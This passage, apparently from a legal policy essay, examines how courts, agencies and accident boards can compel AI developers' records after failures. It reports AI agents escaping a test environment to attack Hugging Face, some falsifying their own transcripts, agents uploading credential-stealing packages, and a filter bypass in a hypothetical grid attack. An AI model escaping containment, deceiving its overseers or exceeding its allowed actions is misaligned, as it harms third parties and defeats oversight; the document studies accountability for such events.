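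The FTC has already used this power on AI developers. In January 2024 it sent compulsory orders to OpenAI, Anthropic and three cloud companies about their investments in one another (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*), and its staff published a report a year later. In September 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI, how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children. Orders of 28 October 2026 on personalised pricing gave nine companies 45 days to reply. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* notes that these orders cover employees' chats and the material employees put into tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC admitted that an earlier pricing study had questioned only consultants and "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions", so what it learns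 depends heavily on whom it questions.

The FTC could use a 6(b) order to ask every leading developer how often its agents have escaped from tests, whether or not anyone was hurt. It is less clear whether the FTC could obtain a model this way. In *Morton Salt*, one company warned that the FTC might next require carmakers to file automobiles as reports, and the Court replied that the power would stop well short of that. A model checkpoint is arguably closer to the car than to a report about it. The FTC can obtain physical things with an investigative demand, but it must then name a possible violation. Section 6(b) still weakens the claim that only liability can force evidence out of a company, because Congress gave the FTC this power without tying it to anyone's fault.

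State attorneys general, such as Alabama's, generally get similar investigative powers from state consumer-protection statutes. Once they sue, as California's has, they can use discovery like any other plaintiff.

### How a private plaintiff gets to the records

People injured by an AI system cannot compel the developer to hand over evidence until they file a complaint, and the developer will usually ask the judge to dismiss it. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a plaintiff in federal court has had to allege facts that make the claim plausible. Judges can postpone discovery while they consider the motion to dismiss, and in expensive cases they often do. A plaintiff may therefore need to know roughly what went wrong inside the company before they can use discovery to investigate it.

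Plaintiffs get around this by using leaks, press reports and the company's own publications. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and that its chief executive had overruled staff who wanted more time. Journalists had described the hurried testing a year earlier. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a defence of negligence law by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, cites this complaint and several similar ones. It also notes that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the first major case of the kind, the judge ruled on the motion to dismiss that a chatbot is a product.

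If the complaint survives, each side can demand material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The plaintiff might request every alert a monitoring system issued between two dates. The company has 30 days to respond, and the lawyers then usually argue about whose files to search and which search terms to use. The plaintiff can also subpoena outsiders, such as a cloud host or an evaluator.

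Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a party to inspect or test software, and the lawyers usually negotiate a protocol. When a group of authors sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI agreed to let their lawyers examine training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection.

Depositions (sworn questioning before trial) can fill in what documents leave out. Each is normally limited to seven hours. A plaintiff can also name a topic, such as how a training run was scored, and require the company to prepare someone to testify about it. This is useful at a large developer, where perhaps no single engineer knows the whole story. A witness who fears prosecution can stay silent, but in a civil case the jury may hold that silence against them, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976).

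Rule 37(e) limits the penalties for losing electronic data. A judge can act if a party should have kept the data for litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot replace it. The judge may then order measures needed to repair the harm to the other side. The judge may tell jurors to assume the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if it meant to deprive its opponent of the data. A developer that wiped its servers in a hurry to contain an attack would probably avoid these harsher sanctions. Even if a judge used them to decide who pays, the logs would still be missing.

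### The orders on ChatGPT's logs

A copyright case has tested these rules most fully on an AI company's records. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other publishers and authors brought similar suits, and the courts combined them before one judge in New York. The plaintiffs wanted to see what ChatGPT had told its users.

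OpenAI normally deleted a conversation within about 30 days of a user's request. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this would break its promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. The order covered hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. It stopped applying to new conversations that September, after the parties reached an agreement.

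They then fought over how many logs OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI held tens of billions. The news organisations asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's counter-offer of a random sample of 20 million, drawn from two years of use. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and produce only conversations that touched on the plaintiffs' work. It said more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant. Judge Wang ordered the company to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She reasoned that conversations containing no copied articles were also relevant, since OpenAI was defending its conduct as fair use and the logs would show what people used ChatGPT for. Judge Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026.

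This sequence gives reason to hope that courts can handle AI evidence. Without new legislation, the judges stopped routine deletion, accepted sampling as a way to deal with the enormous volume, and refused to let the company decide alone what was relevant. But the plaintiffs waited two years for an enforceable order on the sample, and the case was still under way on 20 November 2026, when *Dems Say DOJ Flouted Procedure With OpenAI MDL Letter* (Weld, 2026) reported on a dispute about the Justice Department's intervention. The logs also became available because of OpenAI's fair-use defence, and an accident victim would have to connect each request to different legal issues.

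An outside investigator who works on a developer's own computers risks losing work, as happened earlier in the same case. OpenAI had set up two virtual machines on which the plaintiffs' experts could search its training data. In November 2024, after the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, the plaintiffs reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results stored on one of the machines. Much of the data was recovered, but without its original file names and folders, and the plaintiffs had to redo part of the work. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested.

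### Discovery as a form of regulation

Diego Zambrano, a law professor at Stanford, argues in *Discovery as Regulation* (2020) that discovery serves as a form of regulation. Judges and lawyers usually justify it only as a way to reach accurate verdicts or fair settlements. Agencies have subpoenas to help them enforce statutes, and discovery gives private plaintiffs an equivalent power to enforce the statutes that Congress left mainly to them. Companies behave more carefully when they expect outsiders to read their files, and what one lawsuit uncovers can change practice across an industry. Critics who compare the cost of discovery only with the sum in dispute therefore overlook its benefits to people outside the lawsuit.

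Zambrano's argument does not automatically extend to most claims over an AI accident, because they would come under tort law, which judges made and no legislature designed as a substitute for an agency. *When All Else Fails* (2007), by Wendy Wagner of the University of Texas, is more relevant because it concerns dangerous products. She argues that manufacturers know far more than regulators about the risks of their products and have reasons to preserve that advantage. Agencies depend heavily on what companies submit, and companies can contest each further request. A plaintiff's lawyer can earn a large fee by finding what the agency missed, and a judge can compel the company to produce it. On her account, lawsuits are most useful when the missing information is inside the company, as it is after an AI failure.

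Some evidence supports this. Ramakrishnan cites a study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private litigators played a direct investigative role in starting car recalls. But a lawyer paid from the damages has a reason to stop investigating once the evidence is good enough to win or settle. If proof that staff ignored an alert is enough, nobody on the plaintiff's side will pay experts to work out why training made the model behave as it did.

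### One accident under three liability rules

The evidence a plaintiff can demand also depends on what the plaintiff must prove. A hypothetical accident in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) helps show why. Researchers at a developer test whether a model can write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. Suppose it also disables hospital systems, patients die, and nobody outside the company knows whether the model released the worm on purpose. The patients' families ask for the test logs, containment settings, earlier alerts, staff messages, risk assessments, and the checkpoints and reward scores from training.

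To prove negligence, the families must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the deaths. The messages, alerts and containment records are relevant because they show what staff knew and what they could have done. Other developers' practices are also relevant, because courts treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness.

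Legal scholars disagree about how far back the inquiry can go. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects judges to ask only whether a company used well-established safety techniques, and not whether it should have built the system at all when so little is understood about controlling it. If he is right, the families may struggle to get the records of the decision to train the model. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could find that developing or releasing a dangerous model was itself careless. He has found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers have all claimed that they took reasonable precautions, and this defence makes a company's own testing records relevant to the case.

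Negligence also requires a link between the particular failure and the injury. If the company skipped a safety test, the families must show that the test would have prevented the accident. Weil thinks the opacity of AI models makes this very hard to show, and sees that as a reason for strict liability. The requirement helps root-cause analysis because it gives the families a reason to demand the checkpoint and run the missing test. Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts often relax the requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. This helps victims, but it also means they can win without finding out what the test would have shown.

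Ramakrishnan would relax the burden further. If a model did something much like a crime, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people were entitled to expect, a jury could find negligence without more proof. He concedes that this would weaken plaintiffs' incentive to investigate the company, but accepts that because he thinks it wrong to make a victim with a good claim pay for an inquiry that benefits everyone else, and because juries tend to award more when they see evidence of bad conduct. The early complaints against OpenAI, which are full of allegations about rushed testing, give him some support.

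Under strict liability, the families must prove that the company's system caused the deaths, but not that the company was careless. They can still demand logs linking the worm to the model. A demand for the staff messages is harder to justify, at least once the company concedes that the worm was its own.

A California case about a truck driver suggests how a developer might exploit this. In *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011), the state's supreme court held that an employer who accepts responsibility for a driver's negligence cannot also be sued for hiring him carelessly, so the jury should not have heard about his poor record. A developer under strict liability could likewise admit liability and argue that its internal records no longer matter because only the amount it owes is in dispute.

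A claim for punitive damages would make much of that evidence relevant again. Courts award punitive damages for outrageous conduct, including reckless indifference to other people's safety, so plaintiffs who seek them need to know what managers knew. A California appeals court confirmed in *CRST v. Superior Court* (2017) that an employer's admission does not prevent such a claim. But the plaintiff may need some evidence first. Florida, for example, requires a reasonable showing of evidence for punitive damages before a plaintiff can plead them.

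The parties might also dispute whether strict liability applies. Its main traditional form covers abnormally dangerous activities. To decide whether an activity qualifies, judges consider, among other things, how far reasonable care can reduce the risk, so evidence about containment would become relevant again. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. The families would then have to plead negligence.

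A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would largely shift attention from the developer's management to the model. A plaintiff would have to show that what the system did would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor an intermediary who modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Transcripts would be central evidence, because jurors could infer the equivalent of a human mental state from what the system did.

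**Statutory immunity.** If a legislature protects developers completely, the judge dismisses the complaint and the families get nothing. Most immunity statutes have exceptions, which determine what plaintiffs may ask for. The federal PREP Act, for example, protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products except for wilful misconduct, and it bars discovery until the judge has ruled on any motion to dismiss. Under a similar law that protected AI developers except when they were reckless, the families would have to allege recklessness convincingly before seeing any internal messages. Legislatures can also make immunity conditional on disclosure. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting AI developers from certain claims if they published technical documentation about their models. This would give the public some information before any accident but make it harder to obtain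 more afterwards.

| Records the families want | Negligence | Strict liability | Strict liability plus a punitive claim | Immunity except for recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the test | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant if the complaint survives |
| Containment settings and earlier alerts | Relevant to lack of care | Mostly irrelevant if the company admits that the worm was its own | Relevant if they show a danger that staff knew about | The same as for a punitive claim, if the complaint survives |
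| Staff messages and risk assessments | Relevant | Mostly irrelevant | Relevant | Relevant if the complaint survives |
| Checkpoints and reward scores | Relevant if safer training or more testing might have prevented the accident | Relevant if the company disputes that its model was responsible | Relevant if staff knew what training was rewarding | Relevant on the same condition, if the complaint survives |

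Someone who mainly wants to find root causes should therefore prefer negligence to strict liability, even though strict liability is easier for victims and may do more to deter accidents. The difference would be smaller in practice than in the table, because plaintiffs usually bring several claims together, and one surviving negligence claim is enough to make the internal messages relevant.

### Where private suits fail

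No one can sue over a near miss, because tort law compensates injury and federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered an injury or imminently face one. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that some real harms, such as interference with an election, are spread too widely to support individual claims. They also describe a case in which a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank details and the victim never learns that AI was involved.

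The vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, as Van der Merwe and colleagues point out. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the *Garcia* case and several others, so no trial will test the evidence about how that chatbot came to behave as it did. Protective orders usually prevent plaintiffs from publishing what they obtained in discovery, and a settlement can make that restriction permanent. Some families insist on the right to publish. Relatives of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting kept the right to release thousands of pages of company documents when they settled with the insurers of the gunmaker Remington for $73 million in 2022.

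Cost also rules out many cases. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages have to pay experts for years before they earn anything, and a judge can refuse a request that is too burdensome relative to the claim. A request to rerun a frontier model's training to see what changes would be hard to defend except in the largest cases.

In the largest cases, the damages may exceed everything the company owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that has less than a trillion dollars in assets but risks causing five trillion dollars of damage. Filing for bankruptcy automatically halts most lawsuits against a company, including discovery, although government agencies can generally continue to enforce safety laws. In bankruptcy, creditors can instead ask the court for permission to question almost anyone about the company's conduct, and the court can appoint an examiner. The examiner in the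 Lehman Brothers bankruptcy produced a report of about 2,200 pages on why the bank failed. But an examiner works for the benefit of creditors, and would investigate a training run only if someone's money depended on it.

Outside the common-law countries, courts give plaintiffs much less help in getting evidence. In Germany a party must normally prove its case with evidence it already has, and a judge may order the other side to produce particular documents but not to search its files for whatever might be relevant. French judges can order investigative measures before a suit begins, though they too expect a specific request. Foreign victims of an American developer can instead use 28 U.S.C. 1782, which lets a US court order a company in its district to produce evidence for use in a foreign case. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) that the judge may do so even if the foreign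 country would not allow the same discovery, but may also refuse.

### Europe's new disclosure rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives claimants a limited form of discovery in every member state. Governments have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market or into service after that date. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

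Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require a party to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form if the cost is reasonable, which may help a claimant more than receiving thousands of machine logs.

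Under Article 10, if the defendant fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the case is so technically complex that the claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

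These rules help claimants more than they help establish causes. A developer whose records would be more embarrassing than a finding of defect could refuse to disclose them, accept the presumption of defect and pay damages. An American judge can order the developer to produce the records and hold it in contempt until it does. Some national courts in Europe may have similar powers, but the Directive relies on the presumption.

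Only individuals have a right to compensation under the Directive, although an insurer that has paid a victim or someone acting on victims' behalf can pursue the claim. Individuals can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use professionally. Hugging Face could not have used the Directive, because it is a company and the attack hit its business systems. The families in the worm example would also have difficulty, because the developer was still testing its model and had not put it on the market. The Directive therefore largely excludes internal tests, even those that go catastrophically wrong.

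A second proposal, the draft AI Liability Directive that the European Commission published in September 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It was meant to accompany national laws on fault and would have allowed courts to order the disclosure and preservation of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Companies as well as individuals could have requested an order, in some cases before suing. If a developer disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business attacked by a runaway agent will have to rely on its own country's rules for obtaining documents, or ask an American court for help.

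## The case for investigative powers that need no liability

After a plane crash in the United States, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter the site, examine the wreckage and demand the manufacturer's records, even if nobody has sued or suspects a crime. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone for causing them. Congress gave it its investigative powers directly. If Congress gave investigators of AI failures the same powers, liability would be only one of several ways to get the evidence.

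A law that grants investigative powers without requiring liability would remove obstacles that stop prosecutors, agencies and plaintiffs. Investigators would not need a suspected crime, a victim willing to sue, or a theory that connects the event to consumers, and they could study a near miss. The legislature could also design the powers for AI, for example by letting investigators run an unreleased model on the developer's computers.

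### How an accident board gets evidence

Under 49 U.S.C. 1134, an NTSB investigator who shows credentials and a written notice may enter property where an accident happened or wreckage lies, and "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation". During reasonable hours, the investigator may also inspect any record, process, control or facility related to the accident, including records at the manufacturer's offices. The board decides how to test aircraft parts, who does the testing and who may watch. It can subpoena witnesses and documents, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

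Control over testing would matter a great deal for AI. An accident board with the NTSB's powers could set its own terms for examining a developer's systems, unlike the plaintiffs' experts in the copyright cases against OpenAI.

The NTSB's regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings that have no adverse parties and do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154, nobody may use any part of a board report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. This bar covers the report containing the board's conclusions about the cause, but the board's rules let litigants use its investigators' factual reports, and a federal appeals court recognised that distinction in *Chiron v. NTSB* (1999). Victims' lawyers must still prove the cause with their own experts, but they can start from measurements and interviews that the board has already published. The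 section mentions only civil suits for damages, so its text does not stop a prosecutor from using a report.

The board normally has priority over other federal investigators. It must give priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, determines that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, but it may still continue its own inquiry. The board keeps priority if only recklessness is suspected, so under the same rule an AI board would have kept priority after the Hugging Face attack unless evidence emerged that a person had directed the agents.

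Prosecutors can investigate alongside the board. After the container ship *Dali* brought down a Baltimore bridge in March 2024, FBI agents boarded the ship within three weeks as part of a criminal investigation. The NTSB continued its own investigation and in November 2025 traced the ship's loss of power to a loose wire. A badly placed label had kept the wire from fitting fully into its connector.

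Other countries separate the two kinds of inquiry in a similar way, because Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation requires it. The Annex makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole objective of an investigation, and rules out apportioning blame or liability. Investigators must work separately from any court or agency that apportions blame. A country can still prosecute a pilot or an airline under the Annex. Each country's own law has to supply the investigators' detailed powers.

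The NTSB has already investigated the failure of one AI system, the self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe in 2018. Prosecutors charged only the backup driver, but the board also examined the software and Uber's management. It found that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking, to reduce false alarms. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

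This is probably the best evidence that a no-blame investigation can find out more than a prosecution. It is weaker evidence about compulsion, because Uber cooperated. The NTSB invites companies whose products or staff were involved to join an investigation as parties, and they contribute engineers, though not lawyers. The board relies on this help because it cannot employ a specialist in every machine. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a RAND review the board commissioned, warned that these parties often expect lawsuits and have an interest in the outcome. An AI board might depend on the developer even more, since few outsiders could interpret the records of its training runs.

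### Britain's inspectors for self-driving vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the accident-board model to software that drives. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles to identify and reduce risks, without establishing blame or liability. The inspectors can enter premises, demand information and seize evidence, and obstructing them is an offence.

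The same Act protects the flow of information to the regulator by making it an offence for a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle to give false safety information or withhold information it should have provided. The penalty is heavier if the matter it misreported or left out contributes to a death or serious injury. Inspectors, however, do not need to suspect a crime to investigate.

The government planned to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no record to judge yet. They also have no authority over chatbots or hacking agents.

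### A proposal for AI incidents

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for granting an agency similar powers over AI, based on the US rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system does not pose unacceptable risks such as helping someone carry out a large cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

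This definition includes near misses. Ortega also thinks it would be easier to apply than the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's definition depends on whether an event could plausibly lead to certain serious harms, which a developer's staff may be unable to judge quickly if nobody on duty understands, say, water treatment plants. Ortega concedes that his definition gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. To counter this, he suggests that the agency review each document before the model's release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

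Once the immediate danger had passed, the agency could use what Ortega calls its intelligence-gathering authority to find the root cause. It could demand documents and technical results, question the model extensively, and get some access to its internal workings.

He illustrates this with an attack on an electricity grid. Someone uses a model to write spear-phishing messages (deceptive emails tailored to their recipients) to the grid's employees. The developer had claimed that nobody could get around the model's safeguards, so it recognises this as an incident and reports it six hours after discovery. Twenty days after the report, with the attack contained, the agency demands the complete log of what the attacker typed and how the model responded, including its chain of thought.

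In the log, investigators find a new trick for getting past the filter that screens requests. They then try many variations of the attacker's prompts on the model and look at its logits, the numerical scores it gives to possible next words, to work out which parts of the prompts made the trick work. They also learn that the developer had never tested the model's ability to write such messages, because it had not foreseen the danger in its national security case. Ortega's agency could then order every developer with the same gap to close it and to test its filters against new examples based on the trick.

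The investigators in this story trace a bypassed filter back to a failure of planning without asking whether the developer was negligent. But a human attacker supplied the motive, so they never have to find out why training made a model attack someone on its own. Ortega also limits his plan to publicly released systems, so it would not cover the unreleased model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack, though he notes that developers could in principle write similar documents for internal use.

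Ortega's agency would be as much a regulator as an accident board, because it could issue binding orders. The NTSB can only recommend changes and leaves the rules to the Federal Aviation Administration. A developer answering Ortega's investigators would know that they could turn its answers into such orders.

### What European regulators can demand

A standing regulator can gather evidence before anything goes wrong. Ortega recounts that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed at least two of its staff at every nuclear plant after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. No AI regulator has a comparable presence inside developers, but the EU's AI Act gives officials considerable powers to demand information from them.

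Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. It must then investigate, cooperate with the authorities, and tell them before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

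This rule addresses the problem OpenAI created when it cleaned up after the Hugging Face attack by reinstalling compromised machines. But it only gives the authorities notice, so they would have to act quickly to save the evidence. It also refers to alterations during an investigation, and a company might argue that emergency repairs don't count. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so the rule will probably have little effect before then.

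Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful ones to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, show how uncertain this duty is. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, and the attack on Hugging Face damaged none. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind developers or courts.

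The Act may also not apply to a model that a developer has never put on the European market. Bastians and Herbosch think the attack was reportable largely because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in it and was released publicly on 9 July, while the incident was under way. OpenAI reported the attack. It did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

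Once the AI Office knows about an incident, it can gather evidence beyond the developer's report. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess the developer's compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office may also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to the public, even if it does not suspect the developer of breaking a rule. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

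Article 92 is valuable for root-cause analysis because experts could try to reproduce a failure under controlled conditions. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access, withholds information or gives misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and it made its first binding requests that month.

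These powers have gaps too. Neither article lets officials enter a developer's offices or question an engineer under oath. Under Article 75, the AI Office can make unannounced inspections when the same company built both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. But those inspections are for checking whether the system complies with the Act, so they might not cover an internal test of an unreleased model.

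### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face attack in America?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. Days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that the incident arguably did not meet that definition.

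Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury that results from the theft of a model or from loss of control over one, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The attack caused no such harm. The fourth category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

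Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might qualify as deception, but it was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They also thought the attack arguably happened outside a test designed to elicit it, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. The condition about catastrophic risk seemed the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage and physically hurt nobody.

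Later evidence that some of the agents successfully falsified their own transcripts, noted by Bastians and Herbosch, strengthens the case for deception. The question of catastrophic risk remains open, and it is also unclear whether SB 53 covers the unreleased model. In its recommendations for amending the law, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that public data does not settle whether this model passed that threshold.

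Arnold and Llerena object mainly that a developer must know too much before the duty to report applies. Staff may not be able to tell whether a model deceived them, or whether an event points to a catastrophe, until someone has investigated, and the report is meant to start that investigation.

### Reports without records

If the attack had clearly been reportable, the developer would have had 15 days to send a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, or less if someone's life was in imminent danger. The report would have included the date, the reason the incident qualified, whether it involved internal use of the model, and what LawAI quotes as a "short and plain" description. SB 53 does not let the Office require a technical investigation or even a follow-up report.

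Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would leave open, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, what incentives the agents had, and whether the company had seen similar incidents before. Answering the last question would require the records from May and June, when OpenAI staff noticed the message board and the unusual activity. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials often can't know which details they need until after a serious event, so they would need investigative powers, not just longer reporting forms.

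Developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. LawAI notes that a developer can limit what the Office learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly.

New York and Illinois do not close the gap. New York gives developers less time to report and requires them to register and supply corporate information, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Illinois requires an annual independent audit, which relies more on private experts than on the state's own, according to the law firm Akerman. An auditor may see records that officials do not, but the auditor's job is to check whether a company follows its safety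 policies, not to explain an accident. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds that the three states require reports but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create similar duties at the federal level. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill combines safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports with an emergency power to order shutdowns and a new under secretary of commerce to enforce the rules. Neither his summary nor Slabe's mentions a power to demand the records a report is based on.

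The bill would also override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong. General state laws would remain in force, so an attorney general could presumably still use consumer-protection subpoenas. But a state might lose any investigative powers it had attached to its incident-reporting law.

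| Law | What the authority receives | Can it demand the underlying records? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Reports of serious incidents | Yes, together with access to the model |
| California SB 53 | Short incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | No; officials would have to use other state laws |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports and registration details | The reporting rules provide for no investigation |
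| Illinois SB 315 | Incident reports | The reporting rules provide for no investigation, though private auditors review the largest developers each year |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Published summaries mention no such power |

On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to recommend amendments to the state's law by 16 November, including a wider definition of reportable incidents and outside safety evaluators at AI companies (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). LawAI responded with recommendations that go further. They would let the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the systems with the help of outside experts, and publish what it finds. Developers would have to preserve evidence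 of an incident for five years.

LawAI would also require developers to report certain events even if they cause no harm, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. This would give California most of an accident board's powers without creating new liability for the harm an AI system does. The state's existing law, SB 53, already follows that approach to a limited extent. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks its rules, but the law creates no new liability for damage, as the office of the state senator who wrote it stresses.

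### Don't these powers depend on liability too?

Supporters of liability can reply that a demand for records means little without a penalty for refusing it. Every power described here does depend on such a penalty. A company that defies a court order enforcing an NTSB subpoena risks contempt, and anyone who knowingly hides part of a crashed aircraft can go to prison for up to ten years. If "liability" includes those penalties, outsiders do need liability to compel evidence.

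But this is liability for obstructing an investigation. Officials have to prove that the company withheld something it had a duty to hand over, which they can do without knowing what caused the accident or whether anyone was careless. Slabe's proposed offence and Weil's strict liability would both make developers liable for the harm itself. A legislature could reject both and still punish a developer that refused to give investigators its logs.

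The reply is stronger about the size of the penalty. A developer whose records would expose it to enormous damages might prefer to withhold them and pay a fine, even 3% of its turnover. Investigators therefore need a court that can order the company to produce the records and keep increasing the sanctions until it does. They may also need a separate offence, like Britain's, for executives or companies that mislead them.

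Enforcing a subpoena in court can take years. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the rig's owner, Transocean, refused to comply fully with subpoenas from the US Chemical Safety Board, an accident board with powers similar to the NTSB's. Transocean argued that the board had no authority over an offshore rig. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in September 2014, more than four years after the explosion. A law for AI would need to state clearly that an AI accident board's authority covers unreleased models, internal tests and damage to other companies, because a developer could contest any of these.

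American inspectors may also need a warrant to enter a business. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace-safety inspectors must get one if the business refuses to admit them. They can get it without suspecting a violation, by showing that they chose the business under a neutral inspection plan. The Court has exempted closely regulated industries from the warrant requirement, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four, and a court might well decline to add AI. An AI board could work under this rule, because its inspectors could get a warrant without probable cause of a crime.

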